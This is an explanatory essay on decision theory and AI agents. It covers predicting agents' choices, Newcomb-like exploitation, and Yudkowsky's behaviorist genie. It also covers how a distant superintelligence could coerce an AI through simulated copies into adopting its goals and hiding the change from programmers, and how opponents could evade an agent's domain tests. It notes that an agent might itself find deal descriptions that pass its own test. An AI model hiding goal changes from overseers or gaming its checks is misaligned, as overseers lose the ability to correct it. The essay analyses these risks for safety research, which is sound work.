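### Could an opponent predict an agent well enough?

The Adversarial Offer and the various kinds of blackmail do require the opponent to predict what the agent will do. An opponent with the agent's code can run it and see, but most opponents won't be able to see the agent's model or instructions. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied how well someone could predict such an agent after watching it play a few games.

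The researchers used two games with written messages. In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with each round. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for a single item. The predictor learned from games between 13 leading language models, and the researchers tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. The students' agents all used Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller Flash-Lite version, but they had different instructions and control programs, which the predictor had no access to.

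At each decision, a small language model read the public state of the game and the conversation so far. The researchers used the numbers from its internal layers rather than its answer. A statistical model combined these numbers with the offers, the messages and up to 16 of the same agent's earlier games to estimate whether the agent would accept the current offer.

Shapira and colleagues scored these estimates by AUC, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer higher than a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. In the bargaining game, the best version scored about 0.67 with no earlier games to learn from and 0.83 with 16. In the negotiation game, it scored about 0.81 with none and 0.85 with 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked directly for a prediction, scored 0.06 or 0.07 lower after 16 games. The predictor could also forecast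 an agent's next proposal, with a typical error of $473 when two agents were dividing $10,000.

An AUC of 0.83 guarantees that, with the best cutoff between "will accept" and "will refuse", at least 71% of predictions would be correct if both outcomes were equally common. With a $3 prize, the seller in the Adversarial Offer profits on average if she is right more than two-thirds of the time, and with a prize only just above $2 she needs less accuracy. Predictions this accurate would therefore be enough for her to profit if they carried over to her boxes.

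This accuracy may not carry over completely. An agent's response to an offer depends heavily on how good the offer is, so it is easy to predict that an agent will take a generous one. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured information about the game, including the prices, one version's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.62 in the negotiation game and from 0.83 to 0.78 in the bargaining game. The two boxes have the same price and the same possible prize, so the seller would have to rely on subtler clues, such as a habit of choosing the first item on a list. She would also have to predict the choice before the sale, whereas the predictor in the study had the whole conversation up to the moment of choice.

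The study has other limits. Its games are simpler than real markets, and the predictor needed a large collection of games played by other agents. The agents it predicted also had no particular reason to be unpredictable, whereas a buyer who knew that someone was forecasting his choice might randomize.

An opponent might predict an agent better by running the same model. Many companies build agents on the same few commercial or freely available models, and a model may nearly always give the same answer to the same question, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Andrews and Sarkar's study. The opponent would still have to guess the owner's instructions and the information the agent had received. But this access is close to what KataGo's attackers had, since they could query its network without seeing inside it.

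### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

An opponent also has to know which mistake the agent tends to make. A CDT agent buys the boxes but ignores the termite letter, while an EDT agent refuses the boxes but pays when it gets the letter. An opponent could find out by asking a model about problems of this kind, as Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) did in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some of their questions have answers that every decision theorist would accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a particular case. Others are about what the agent should do when the theories disagree.

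The models' views varied considerably, but each model's views were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to be more favorable to EDT. If models acted on the views they expressed, XOR blackmail would work better against the most capable ones than the Adversarial Offer would.

But a model that recommends one-boxing when asked may not act like an EDT agent when it is spending its owner's money. It may know the standard arguments from philosophical writing but fail to connect them with a sale where nobody mentions Newcomb's problem. Its instructions could also change how it chooses. The 2024 results come from models that are now old, so an opponent would have to test the current agent in the situation they planned to use.

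### Losses from bad judgement and losses from a decision theory

None of these studies documents a deployed agent that lost money because of its decision theory. The closest example, which Huang and colleagues cite from the Wall Street Journal, is an AI system that ran a vending machine. Journalists used false claims and forged documents to persuade it to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss. This deployed system lost money because it believed false information, which could happen to an agent with any decision theory.

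Telling the two kinds of loss apart would take an experiment. A researcher could offer an agent the two boxes at $1 each, with a $3 prize, and vary the prediction's accuracy. If the seller predicts correctly with probability *q*, an EDT or FDT buyer expects to gain (1 − *q*) × $3 − $1 from buying a box, and stops buying once *q* is above two-thirds. A CDT buyer keeps buying even when the seller's predictions are 99% accurate.

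The researcher would also have to ask the agent how likely its chosen box was to be empty. If the agent bought a box from a 99% accurate predictor because it had overlooked the prediction, it would have misunderstood the offer. If it knew that the box it chose was almost certainly empty, and bought it anyway because its choice could not change the contents, the mistake would come from its decision theory.

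## Keeping an AI from modelling other minds

A developer who doubts that an AI will choose well around predictors and blackmailers could try to build one that never thinks about them. The most explicit proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, an AI that models minds only through an approved class of models. "Genie" is Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. Arbital compares this AI to psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who worked when scientists lost prestige by discussing what went on inside people's heads.

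An AI kept from modelling other minds could still be very good with material objects and technology. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, it might even be able to invent nanotechnology. But it would find it hard to manipulate its programmers if it barely understood people, and harder to improve its own mind if it barely understood minds in general. It would also avoid "mindcrime", here meaning modelling a person in such detail that the model is itself a person, whom the AI could then harm or delete. The restriction would also stop the AI from reasoning about a powerful, hostile mind far away and changing its behaviour as a result.

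### Threats from an imagined mind

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes how an AI could be blackmailed without receiving a message, because it learns of the threat through its own reasoning. While trying to work out what a distant superintelligence would do, the AI imagines one that wants only to make paperclips. It concludes that this superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers.

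Whether the AI gives in depends partly on its decision theory. If the AI and the paperclip maximizer are too far apart to affect each other causally, a CDT agent has no reason to obey, because nothing it does can cause the maximizer to hold back. An FDT agent might think the maximizer is computing the same decision function, so that its own answer makes a difference there. As with ordinary blackmail, it might then give in if it thought refusing would not discourage the threat. According to the article, an agent is therefore not in danger if it cannot model a dangerous mind or cannot consider "logical" decision theories, the family that includes FDT.

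Yudkowsky advises designing the first AI so that it does not think about aliens at all. No known task requires a genie to think about distant superintelligences. However, a capable AI would naturally consider them, for example when asking why people have seen no sign of alien civilizations, so its developers would have to work against that tendency.

### Simulated copies

A distant superintelligence might also affect an AI by making it doubt which world it is in. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) explains the attack using an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want and identifies them as whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives.

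1. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of the AI, each with experiences that the original cannot tell from its own.
2. The AI works out that this is happening and concludes that it is probably one of the copies.
3. The "programmers" behind its keystrokes are then probably part of the simulation, and they want whatever the superintelligence has made them want.
4. The AI acts on those wishes, including in the one case where it is the original.

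If there are 999 copies and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it assigns a probability of only 0.1% to its programmers being real. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's simulation argument. As the philosopher Preston Greene summarizes it, anyone who sees a substantial chance that our civilization will one day run many simulations of its ancestors should believe that we are probably in a simulation.

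The attack could use few resources compared with what it might win, which is everything the AI might one day control. If running each copy uses a millionth of that, running 999 copies uses about a thousandth, so the attack gains more than it uses on average if it works more than about one time in 1,000. The superintelligence would prefer to make the AI expect the copies without running any.

Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he expects the attack to work by default. The AI must reason about what causes its experiences, treating itself as part of the physical world. It must believe that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care what happens here. And its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings in a way that someone can exploit. He credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with noticing the security problem, and Rolf Nelson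 with an earlier, less general suggestion that a friendly AI could use simulations to influence an unfriendly one.

An AI that only answers questions may be vulnerable too. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* considers a civilization that relies on an AI's predictions before a major decision. Someone in another universe could influence the decision by running short simulations that contain little besides the AI.

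An AI might not be so easily fooled. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an article on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects trying to control an AI by making it suspect that it is in a simulation. The real world is large and detailed, contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and has far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. These clues would help an AI see through a simulation built by a company, but would help less if the builder were a superintelligence that had the resources to imitate them.

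A commenter on Arbital argues that an AI should learn from experience that it is not in a simulation. If believing that it is in one leads to only a few mistakes, people can limit the damage by correcting them. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes, but the commenter hopes it would learn the general lesson after about a hundred. It could learn even faster if simulations tended to become apparent. For example, if each test exposed half of the remaining simulations, 17 tests without an exposure would reduce the odds that the AI is in a simulation from about 100,000 to 1 to less than even.

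However, a superintelligence could keep every copy's experiences identical to the original's until the moment that mattered, so the AI would learn nothing from the tests. Another commenter adds that the copies might really exist, in which case the AI would be right to think it is probably a copy, and a safeguard that only removes false beliefs would not help. Yudkowsky suggests giving the programmers a switch that the AI senses directly, so that at least one check on its behavior does not depend on who it thinks is giving the orders. He also hopes for alarms that would go off if the AI started to imagine distant superintelligences trying to hack it.

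### Recognizing a model of a mind

To keep an AI from modeling minds, developers need to know when it is starting to do so. Arbital describes two broad designs. One is a self-modifying AI that detects when a modeling problem is turning into a problem about a mind and switches to an approved model. The other is an AI that does not improve itself and runs on known algorithms, which its developers have shaped to have little ability to model people. The first design might need:

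- a test that screens every hypothesis the AI considers, and every program it might run or change in itself, for models that could be people;
- a class of human models that are clearly not people, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human or something that humans partly affect;
- a way to tell when the AI is modeling a distant civilization, and either stop it or remove its reason to try;
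- a way to make the AI keep these restrictions when it modifies itself.

Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), defined the test for persons as one that must return 1 for any person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 proves that a model is safe to run. A test that always returned 1 would be safe, but the AI could not run any models. Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial test. When a reader asked why the AI couldn't find one itself, he replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

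Even a perfect version of this test would miss some models that an opponent could exploit. Blackmail works if the victim believes "she will cause a crash unless I pay", and that belief is much too simple to be a person. Preventing blackmail therefore requires a different test from preventing mindcrime.

Removing one subject from an AI's knowledge is also hard, because most facts are connected to others. Yudkowsky, in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), asks how to build an AI that predicts everything else in the world without knowing or wanting to know what is in your basement. To predict the rest of the house accurately, it might build something that did the job of a model of the basement without technically being one. He also imagines a good mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime. She would have to avoid adding up its digits, which shows that it is divisible by nine, and she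 could not safely multiply 3 by 111. He wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to make such an exclusion last in an AI that can change itself.

A business AI would have the same trouble with its competitors. If it learned that a rival's price falls two days after its own, it could use that pattern in place of a model of the rival's manager. Distant aliens may be easier to exclude, since nobody can see any and leaving them out should not make the AI's other predictions worse. Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion may serve its purpose without making the AI perfectly ignorant of the excluded subject and perfectly knowledgeable about everything else.

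People could instead approve each subject by hand, but an AI that started one new kind of human model every second would need 86,400 approvals a day.

### Christiano's objections and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano made the main objections to the behaviorist genie in a comment on Arbital. He would find it shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He thinks they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. He also doubts that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If developers could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people, he would take that as a sign that something was deeply wrong and would probably cause harm in another way. He concludes that the idea is not worth attention until researchers run out of more urgent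 things to think about.

He makes related objections to the worry that an AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence, which could then break out. He argues that this would matter only if AI progress were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens was the best way forward. By the time AI systems had enough computing power to do this, they would also be reasoning about their own thinking, and developers would already need them to judge their own weaknesses accurately. He adds that if safety researchers raise strange concerns on weak grounds, other researchers may dismiss their sound concerns too.

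Yudkowsky replies that he has in mind an AI whose designers have given it goals that lead it to use only a fraction of its abilities. If it thinks deeply about hostile superintelligences, it may end up containing a smaller mind without those limits. He agrees that he would not start with this danger when talking to people who already had trouble taking AI risks seriously. He explains why this kind of AI would be more exposed than others, but does not address Christiano's point about lost usefulness.

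In the discussion of *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano compares a genie that asks a person for each instruction with one that usually predicts what the person would say and asks only occasionally. He argues that the second will fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the first would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) accepts this only "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, someone who has not seen the last 99 questions may answer the next one differently than someone who has. Christiano thinks consulting people on every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. The main new catastrophic risk he sees in letting an AI predict people is that it might come to think it is in a simulation.

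Yudkowsky argues for keeping people involved partly because their intuitions make them reluctant to give everything away to a blackmailer, or to a stranger who describes an enormous but very unlikely disaster. An AI that is superhumanly good at answering well-specified questions may not share that reluctance.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and MIRI, argue for a milder version of the idea, giving reasons to be cautious about AI designs that use models of people. They acknowledge that much safety research relies on such models to teach an AI what people value, so a developer who excluded them would lose many existing methods. The restriction would be even harder to apply to today's language models, which learn from human writing and can already discuss blackmail and Newcomb's problem.

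### Ignorance as a defense against the earlier attacks

Yudkowsky and Christiano did not apply the restriction to the sales, letters and trades in the earlier sections, so this section analyzes how it would work in those cases. The restriction should help most against attacks that depend on what the victim understands about the opponent, and less when the opponent only has to understand the victim.

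An AI that never thought about distant minds would be safe from blackmail by an imagined mind and from the attack with simulated copies, because both depend on the victim understanding the threat. Ordinary blackmail also works only if the victim sees that paying will prevent the harm. If the researcher with the computer virus knew that a trader could not understand her demand, she would leave it alone. But if she wrongly thought that it understood, or had already committed to making the threat, the trader would suffer a crash that it could have paid to prevent had it understood her demand. She could also send her demand to the trader's owner.

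An opponent might even be able to train the AI to pay. Skinner's psychology dealt extensively with rewards and punishments, so the approved models might include simple patterns such as "damage follows when I don't pay". Suppose an opponent demands $10 and, after each refusal, spends $5 to cause $50 of damage. If the AI learns the pattern after 20 refusals, he has spent $100, which he recovers with the next ten payments.

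Statistics could also lead an EDT agent to pay in XOR blackmail, even if it knows nothing about how the sender chooses recipients. If the agent has records of earlier letters, it will see that recipients who paid had sound houses and those who refused had termites, so it will treat paying as evidence that its own house is sound.

The seller in the Adversarial Offer fills the boxes she expects the buyer to leave. She needs to predict the buyer, but he doesn't need to know that she can. Suppose an AI that cannot model her starts out as if it had already opened ten boxes and found five full. It values a box at $1.50, so it buys one for $1. If the seller is right 75% of the time, about a quarter of the boxes it buys will be full. After 20 purchases, it will typically have found five more full boxes, or ten out of 30 in all. A box is then worth only $1 to it, so after losing about $5 it has no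 reason to buy another, whereas a CDT buyer who understood the prediction would keep buying.

This protection works only if the AI judges the boxes by what happened when it bought them. If it also looks inside the boxes it leaves, it will learn that at least one of the two is always full, and a CDT agent that knows this will keep buying. The AI could also lose a lot of money while it learns. At $1,000 a box, with a $3,000 prize, it would lose about $5,000 over the same 20 purchases, and the seller could then start again with a product that the AI did not recognize as similar.

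Money pumps don't require the victim to understand the trader, but some work only if the victim can predict its own choices. A behaviorist genie might have to avoid detailed models of its own mind as well as other people's. If the professor with cyclic preferences could not predict her own later choices, the dean's upfront pump would fail. Judging each offer by itself, she would refuse to pay $20 for the contract she already held, refuse the one she liked less, and then accept the one she preferred, at no charge. But the dean could still take $60 from her with his original sequence of bribes, which requires no foresight from her.

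## Does keeping to well-understood problems invite attack?

A ban on modeling other minds stops an agent from thinking about one subject. Under the restricted-domain strategy, the agent can think about anything, but it acts on its decision theory only in problems where its designers know the theory works.

### The case for restriction

The simplest argument for restriction is that hard cases are rare. If a purchasing agent makes a million decisions a year and only one is an Adversarial Offer, CDT costs the agent's owner an average of 25 cents a year, far less than replacing the theory would. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the deflationary argument and cite discussions of it going back to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1989.

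Savage had a different reason for confining his theory to small worlds. His axioms require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with each other, and Binmore asks why anyone should care about that. Physicists, for example, keep both quantum theory and relativity, even though the two contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Savage valued consistency as a way to check gut feelings. A person imagines each piece of information she might receive, asks what she would then believe, and revises her judgements until they fit together. Savage did this himself when he learned, in an encounter with the economist Maurice Allais, that his answers to some questions about gambles were inconsistent.

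The check works only in a small world, where, according to Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds*, it is always feasible to think through the possible consequences before acting. In a large world, some problems can't be thought through until they arise. Binmore's examples include the credit crunch of 2007–2008. Someone who had never considered such an event would have to rethink her beliefs when it happened, and consistency with her old beliefs would be a poor guide to what she should believe now.

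In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore defends the restriction Savage placed on his decision theory. He thinks economists can keep using the theory, which he considers as good a modeling tool as any other, as long as they stop claiming that it is the one rational way to decide in every situation. A causal decision theorist could likewise keep using CDT without claiming that it handles problems involving predictors. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine one complaining that judging CDT by the Adversarial Offer is like judging a car by how it performs underwater.

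### When someone profits from the rare case

Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that they can say little against the reply that CDT does not cover cases like the Adversarial Offer, but they expect most decision theorists to dislike it. The Adversarial Offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best, so it would be odd for CDT to cover only Newcomb's problem. Even if the reply is right, designers still need a theory that covers such cases, because people can predict what a computer program will do.

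The comparison with a car also assumes that nobody can deliberately make the problems an agent handles badly more common. If a seller spends $0.05 to set up each Adversarial Offer and gains an average of $0.25, she has a reason to make as many as she can. An agent that always buys would lose $2,500 a day at 10,000 offers a day, compared with 25 cents a year at one offer a year.

Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish this kind of loss from merely earning less than a rival. Any decision theory earns less than some other theory in a problem that pays agents just for using the other one, so no theory earns the most in every problem. But whoever sets up such a problem has to pay the winners and collects nothing from the losers. To make a profit, an opponent needs the agent to give up money voluntarily, when it could have kept it.

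Bales draws a related distinction between money pumps that arise from ordinary events and those an adversary sets up. Ordinary events can lead an agent through a losing series of choices, but that possibility justifies protection only against losses that are likely to arise this way. An adversary could target any exploitable preference, including one that ordinary events would never expose.

The incentive argument is strongest against an agent that applies CDT everywhere. If an agent that restricts CDT to well-understood problems recognized the Adversarial Offer, it could decline and lose nothing, so the seller would profit only from offers that got past the agent's domain test. The restriction's protection therefore depends on how well the test and the fallback withstand deliberate attacks.

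### Where to draw the boundary

Savage's distinction between small and large worlds is a poor basis for a domain test. Bloch (2007), in *Comment on "Making Decisions in Large Worlds" by Ken Binmore*, describes it as hardly formal or precise. Binmore thinks Savage would clearly have counted finance and macroeconomics as large worlds, but is unsure how complex or surprising a world must be to count as large. On that reading, an AI that trades shares would always be operating in a large world.

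The distinction also fails to exclude problems with predictors, since the Adversarial Offer is a small world just as Newcomb's problem is. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds?* describes a small world as one where the agent has a table of the possible states, acts and consequences, and Binmore himself says that a game is a small world "almost by definition". An agent that used CDT in every small world would therefore buy a box.

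Experiments on a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg suggest that a test should also consider who controls the situation. An urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. People usually prefer a bet on red to the same bet on black, apparently because they dislike not knowing the odds. Binmore and two colleagues found very little of this dislike in their own version. Binmore thinks the crucial difference was that the experimenter could not easily manipulate the draw. He also cites a study in which merely asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made them more averse to unknown odds. Even a very small world like an urn becomes less simple if someone who profits from your mistake can choose the balls.

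A domain test could instead compare the recommendations of different decision theories and trigger the fallback whenever they differ. Comparing CDT with EDT would catch some of the schemes in earlier sections and miss others.

| Situation | CDT | EDT | Does the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | buy a box | decline | yes |
| Termite letter | refuse | pay | yes |
| Virus already released, payment would stop it | pay | pay | no |
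| Other driver has thrown out his steering wheel | swerve | swerve | no |
| One of the dean's trades with the professor | accept | accept | no |

Adding FDT to the test would catch the virus case, because an FDT trader refuses if it thinks the researcher predicts well enough. But FDT has no general method for working out what depends on an agent's decision, so the test would be least reliable in unfamiliar cases. No choice of theories would catch the dean case, because the problem there is the professor's preferences.

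This test can also miss a problem because of how the agent expects to act later. If an agent expects to follow CDT on Tuesday, CDT and EDT both recommend paying $0.20 on Monday to cancel the sale, even though paying is part of a Dutch book. The test has to examine the whole sequence of decisions to find the problem.

### Disguise, false alarms and the fallback

An opponent can attack an agent restricted to well-understood problems by disguising a hard problem as an ordinary one, by triggering the agent's fallback to block useful work, or by profiting from whatever the fallback does. These examples are hypothetical.

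To disguise the Adversarial Offer, the seller could advertise two sealed boxes, guarantee that at least one holds $3, and not mention how she fills them. If the agent cannot find out about the prediction, it will buy a box under CDT, EDT or FDT, so the restriction leaves it no worse off than a better theory would. The restriction fails when the agent's test overlooks relevant information that the agent has. For example, the seller might write in the terms of sale that the contents "reflect your purchase history". An EDT agent that understood the implications would decline, while a CDT agent whose test searched only for the word "prediction" would buy.

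A seller can also redesign an offer to get around a defense. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty because the seller expected him to toss a coin. The seller can respond by raising the prize. If the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty, he must give at least one of them a 10% or higher chance of being full. A $12 prize then makes that box worth at least $1.20 to him, which is more than the $1 price. The seller profits on average if the box he takes is full less than one time in 12.

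An adversary can stop the agent from working by setting off its fallback. Suppose a freight company's agent stops for ten minutes to consult its owner whenever someone claims to have predicted its choice. A rival could keep it idle for an eight-hour day with 48 messages. If each message costs $0.05 and the agent earns $100 an hour, the rival spends $2.40 to cost the company $800, and might also win some of its customers.

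If the agent reacts to every claim that someone has predicted its behavior, anyone can stop it with a lie. Requiring proof makes the test harder to set off, but it also lets a real predictor avoid the test by keeping quiet.

If the agent's fallback is to do nothing whenever it meets something strange, an opponent can make inaction expensive. A supplier might write a contract that renews at $1,200 a year unless the customer signs a cancellation form, then fill the form with odd clauses about predictions. The agent would decline to sign, and its owner would pay for another year.

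If the agent's fallback is to ask a human, an opponent can charge it for a way to avoid asking. Suppose each question takes $5 worth of the owner's time. A seller offers a strangely worded contract, then a plain one for the same goods at $4 more. The agent saves $1 by choosing the plain contract over asking about the strange one, and the seller collects $4 for removing a difficulty she created. The agent would have the same reason to pay as a CDT buyer who pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale.

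A fallback that makes its own decisions needs its own decision theory. Binmore says Savage offers nothing definitive for large worlds. He proposes giving an unfamiliar event a lower and an upper probability and averaging them. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of drawing a white ball lies between 0 and 2/3. With a simple average of 1/3, the agent would value a bet that pays $3 on white at $1. An opponent who had put no white balls in the urn could sell it that bet for 90 cents every time. Binmore prefers a geometric average, which is the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together. This gives 0, so the agent would refuse the bet, even from an honest seller.

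The agent may even help an opponent get past its domain test. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an evolutionary search program whose task was to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. An agent that earns rewards for completed deals might likewise find a description of a strange deal that passes the test, or a seller could supply one.

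### Offers, threats and predictions

If the agent's fallback is to decline, it loses only its time and whatever the deal was worth when the test flags an offer. Binmore notes that the standard Dutch book argument assumes an agent that must always take one side or the other of any bet, and he wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do so. An agent that knows it will decline both boxes on Tuesday also has no reason to pay on Monday, because it expects to lose nothing by waiting.

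An agent that declines to decide how to respond to a threat still faces the threat. Suppose the AI trader has one day to pay $100 million or suffer a $150 million crash, and its fallback is to consult a committee that meets once a week. The committee won't meet until after the crash, so consulting it has the same effect as refusing to pay. The owner could let the trader pay small demands without asking, but opponents might discover the limit. If the limit were $10,000, a daily demand for $9,999 would cost the owner about $3.65 million a year.

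The owner therefore has to decide in advance how the agent will respond to threats. FDT differs from CDT and EDT on this question, which the restriction was supposed to postpone. A slow committee may still be useful. If the researcher with the virus knows that nobody can approve a payment within a day, she has no reason to release it. The trader then gets the benefit of a refusal policy without following a policy-selecting theory. But the delay won't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it or has already committed to attacking.

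Others can also predict an agent without its consent. Suppose a lender offers $1,000 only to agents that she predicts will repay $1,100, and an agent could use the money to earn $300. If the agent's fallback is to freeze whenever it notices it has been predicted, the lender may foresee that it won't repay on time and offer it nothing. The agent then loses a chance to make $200, and it never sees an offer that it could test.

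Predictions of an agent's behavior are common in business, where lenders, insurers and competitors all act on forecasts. Soares and Fallenstein argue that practical agents have to choose well when others act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of what they will do. In many of these cases, the agent's choice also affects its reputation, which gives even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) a reason to keep its promises. A test that excluded every problem involving such predictions would therefore keep the agent out of much ordinary trade that it could handle well.

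### How good the test has to be

The test must catch enough bad offers to make them unprofitable for the opponent. Suppose he spends $0.05 to make each one. If the offer gets past the test, he gains $0.25 and the agent loses the same amount. If the test catches it, he gains nothing. When the test catches a share *d* of bad offers, he makes an average of (1 − *d*) × $0.25 − $0.05 per offer, so attacking is profitable until the test catches 80% of them.

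| Share of bad offers caught | Opponent's average profit per offer | Agent's loss from 10,000 bad offers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.20 | $2,500 |
| 60% | $0.05 | $1,000 |
| 79% | $0.0025 | $525 |
| 80% | $0 | $500 |
| 90% | −$0.025 | $250 |

Above 80%, an opponent who cares only about money stops making the offers, so the agent loses nothing rather than the amount in the table.

The test will also reject some honest offers. Suppose the agent gets 100,000 honest offers a day, each worth $0.50 to it, and the test wrongly rejects 2% of them. That costs another $1,000 a day. If the test catches 60% of bad offers, the total cost is $2,000 a day, compared with $2,500 without the test. But if the agent got fewer than about 6,700 bad offers a day, false alarms would cost more than the test saved.

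If the test caught slightly more than 80% of bad offers, opponents would give up. That would be an improvement even if the false-alarm rate rose to almost 4%, because the agent would lose slightly less than $2,000 a day. The owner might then find it hard to keep the test. With no bad offers, every alarm would be false, and the test would seem to cost nearly $2,000 a day for nothing. But if he relaxed it, opponents would have a reason to return.

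The 80% figure also assumes that each bad offer has an independent chance of getting through. A deterministic test may instead always catch some disguises and never catch others. If it misses 40% of disguises, an opponent who tries new ones at random needs an average of 2.5 attempts to find one that works, at a cost of 12.5 cents. He can then reuse it for every offer, and the agent loses the full $2,500 a day. Even if the test misses only 1% of disguises, the average of 100 attempts he needs costs $5, which he recovers within about 25 sales. The attackers who beat KataGo could likewise keep practicing against a fixed copy until they found a weakness.

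### Secrecy, human review, loss limits and learning

Secrecy can slow this search. If the agent declines without giving a reason, the opponent doesn't know whether the test detected his disguise or the agent disliked the price. The owner could also change the test often, so a successful disguise soon stops working. Secrecy helps less if the opponent has a copy of the agent, since he can try disguises on the copy with almost no effort.

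Secrecy can do harm when the agent faces threats, because a policy of refusing to pay deters a blackmailer only if she knows or can predict it. An owner may therefore want to publish how the agent responds to threats but hide how it screens offers. This is difficult if both depend on the same code.

Human reviewers could approve some of the honest offers that the test rejects, but they are expensive. With 60% detection and 2% false alarms, the test flags 6,000 bad offers and 2,000 honest ones each day. If a review takes one minute and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, checking all 8,000 costs $4,000. Even perfect reviewers would recover only the $1,000 that the agent loses to false alarms. If each deal were worth 100 times as much, they would recover $100,000 for the same $4,000. It therefore makes sense to review only large deals, although an opponent who knows the threshold can keep his offers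 below it. He can also flood the reviewers with flagged offers, or try to deceive them.

A limit on losses works even when the test fails. If the agent stops dealing with anyone who has cost it $50 that day, a single opponent can take no more than about $50 instead of $1,000. The opponent could get around this by trading under 20 names. A limit on the agent's total losses would prevent that, but it would also let a rival shut the agent down for the rest of the day by causing the maximum loss early on. Neither limit helps against a threat, because the opponent decides how much harm to threaten.

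The limit also depends on the owner recognizing a loss, which takes time when the results vary. At the original prices in the Adversarial Offer, the buyer loses $1 three-quarters of the time and gains $2 otherwise. A common statistical rule is to suspect a real loss when the average result is at least two standard errors below zero, where the standard error measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance. A typical run of purchases would reach this threshold after about 108 boxes, when the buyer has lost about $27.

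A less accurate seller can take more money before the buyer's records clearly show that something is wrong. If she is right 51% of the time and offers a $2.02 prize, the buyer loses an average of about one cent per box. It takes about 39,000 boxes to meet the same standard, and by then he has lost about $400.

The records are useful even if the agent doesn't learn from its losses, because the owner can set an accounting rule that blocks any seller after a long run of losses. A CDT agent that understands the Adversarial Offer is an example of an agent that doesn't learn this way.

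To learn from losses, the agent also has to survive them. According to a post Clifton co-wrote on reducing risks from advanced AI, some theoretical results about learning assume unlimited chances to try different strategies. Under that assumption, an agent that falls into a trap can always try again, but in reality some events are irreversible. A business agent that signs away the company's main patent cannot undo the loss and try again. The owner therefore needs a limit on each deal as well as on the running total.

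### Waiting for a better theory

All these measures are supposed to be temporary. The restricted-domain strategy assumes that human researchers or the AI itself will eventually develop a more general theory.

One argument for waiting is that a capable AI would notice exploitable flaws in its decision theory and repair them, just as researchers noticed the flaws in CDT. It might do so before meeting an opponent able to exploit them. On this view, designers should worry more about whether the AI shares their goals. The argument depends on how soon the AI makes the repair. If the chance of someone exploiting a flaw is 2% each year, the risk is about 4% over two years but about 18% over ten.

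Yudkowsky has said that designers could plausibly use a CDT agent as their first advanced AI if it had a limited task, thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. He still wants them to understand the more general theory so that they know what to exclude. In the same way, he would trust a programmer who understood a complicated sorting method but chose a simpler one because it was easier to debug. He would trust the programmer less if they chose the simpler one because it was the best they thought they could understand.

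He also doubts that a CDT agent would repair itself fully. Suppose a CDT agent has to divide $10 with a policy-selecting agent, which predicts that the CDT agent will accept a single cent and so holds out for $9.99. The CDT agent could build a successor that refuses such deals, but it believes its choice of design can't change a policy the other agent has already settled on, so it builds a successor that also accepts a cent. One objection is that the other agent would have to know where the successor came from, and the successor could hide its origins.

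Soares and Fallenstein give a more general reason not to leave the repair to the AI. They are willing to delegate research when doing so is safe, as with computer vision, but think it risky to delegate a crucial task before people understand exactly what the task is. They also think causal reasoning may be powerful enough to support AI systems that are smarter than people but still systematically choose badly. If so, designers cannot assume that a system capable enough to be dangerous has already fixed its decision theory.

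Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that human researchers can find and correct every flaw in a decision theory. Nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, and any proposed definition might itself be flawed, so researchers can't rule out having missed one, however long they search. He would therefore rather work out how to make an AI good at philosophy, so that it can find and correct the flaws itself. He compares this to factoring a large number, where looking for a general method is easier than finding the factors by hand.

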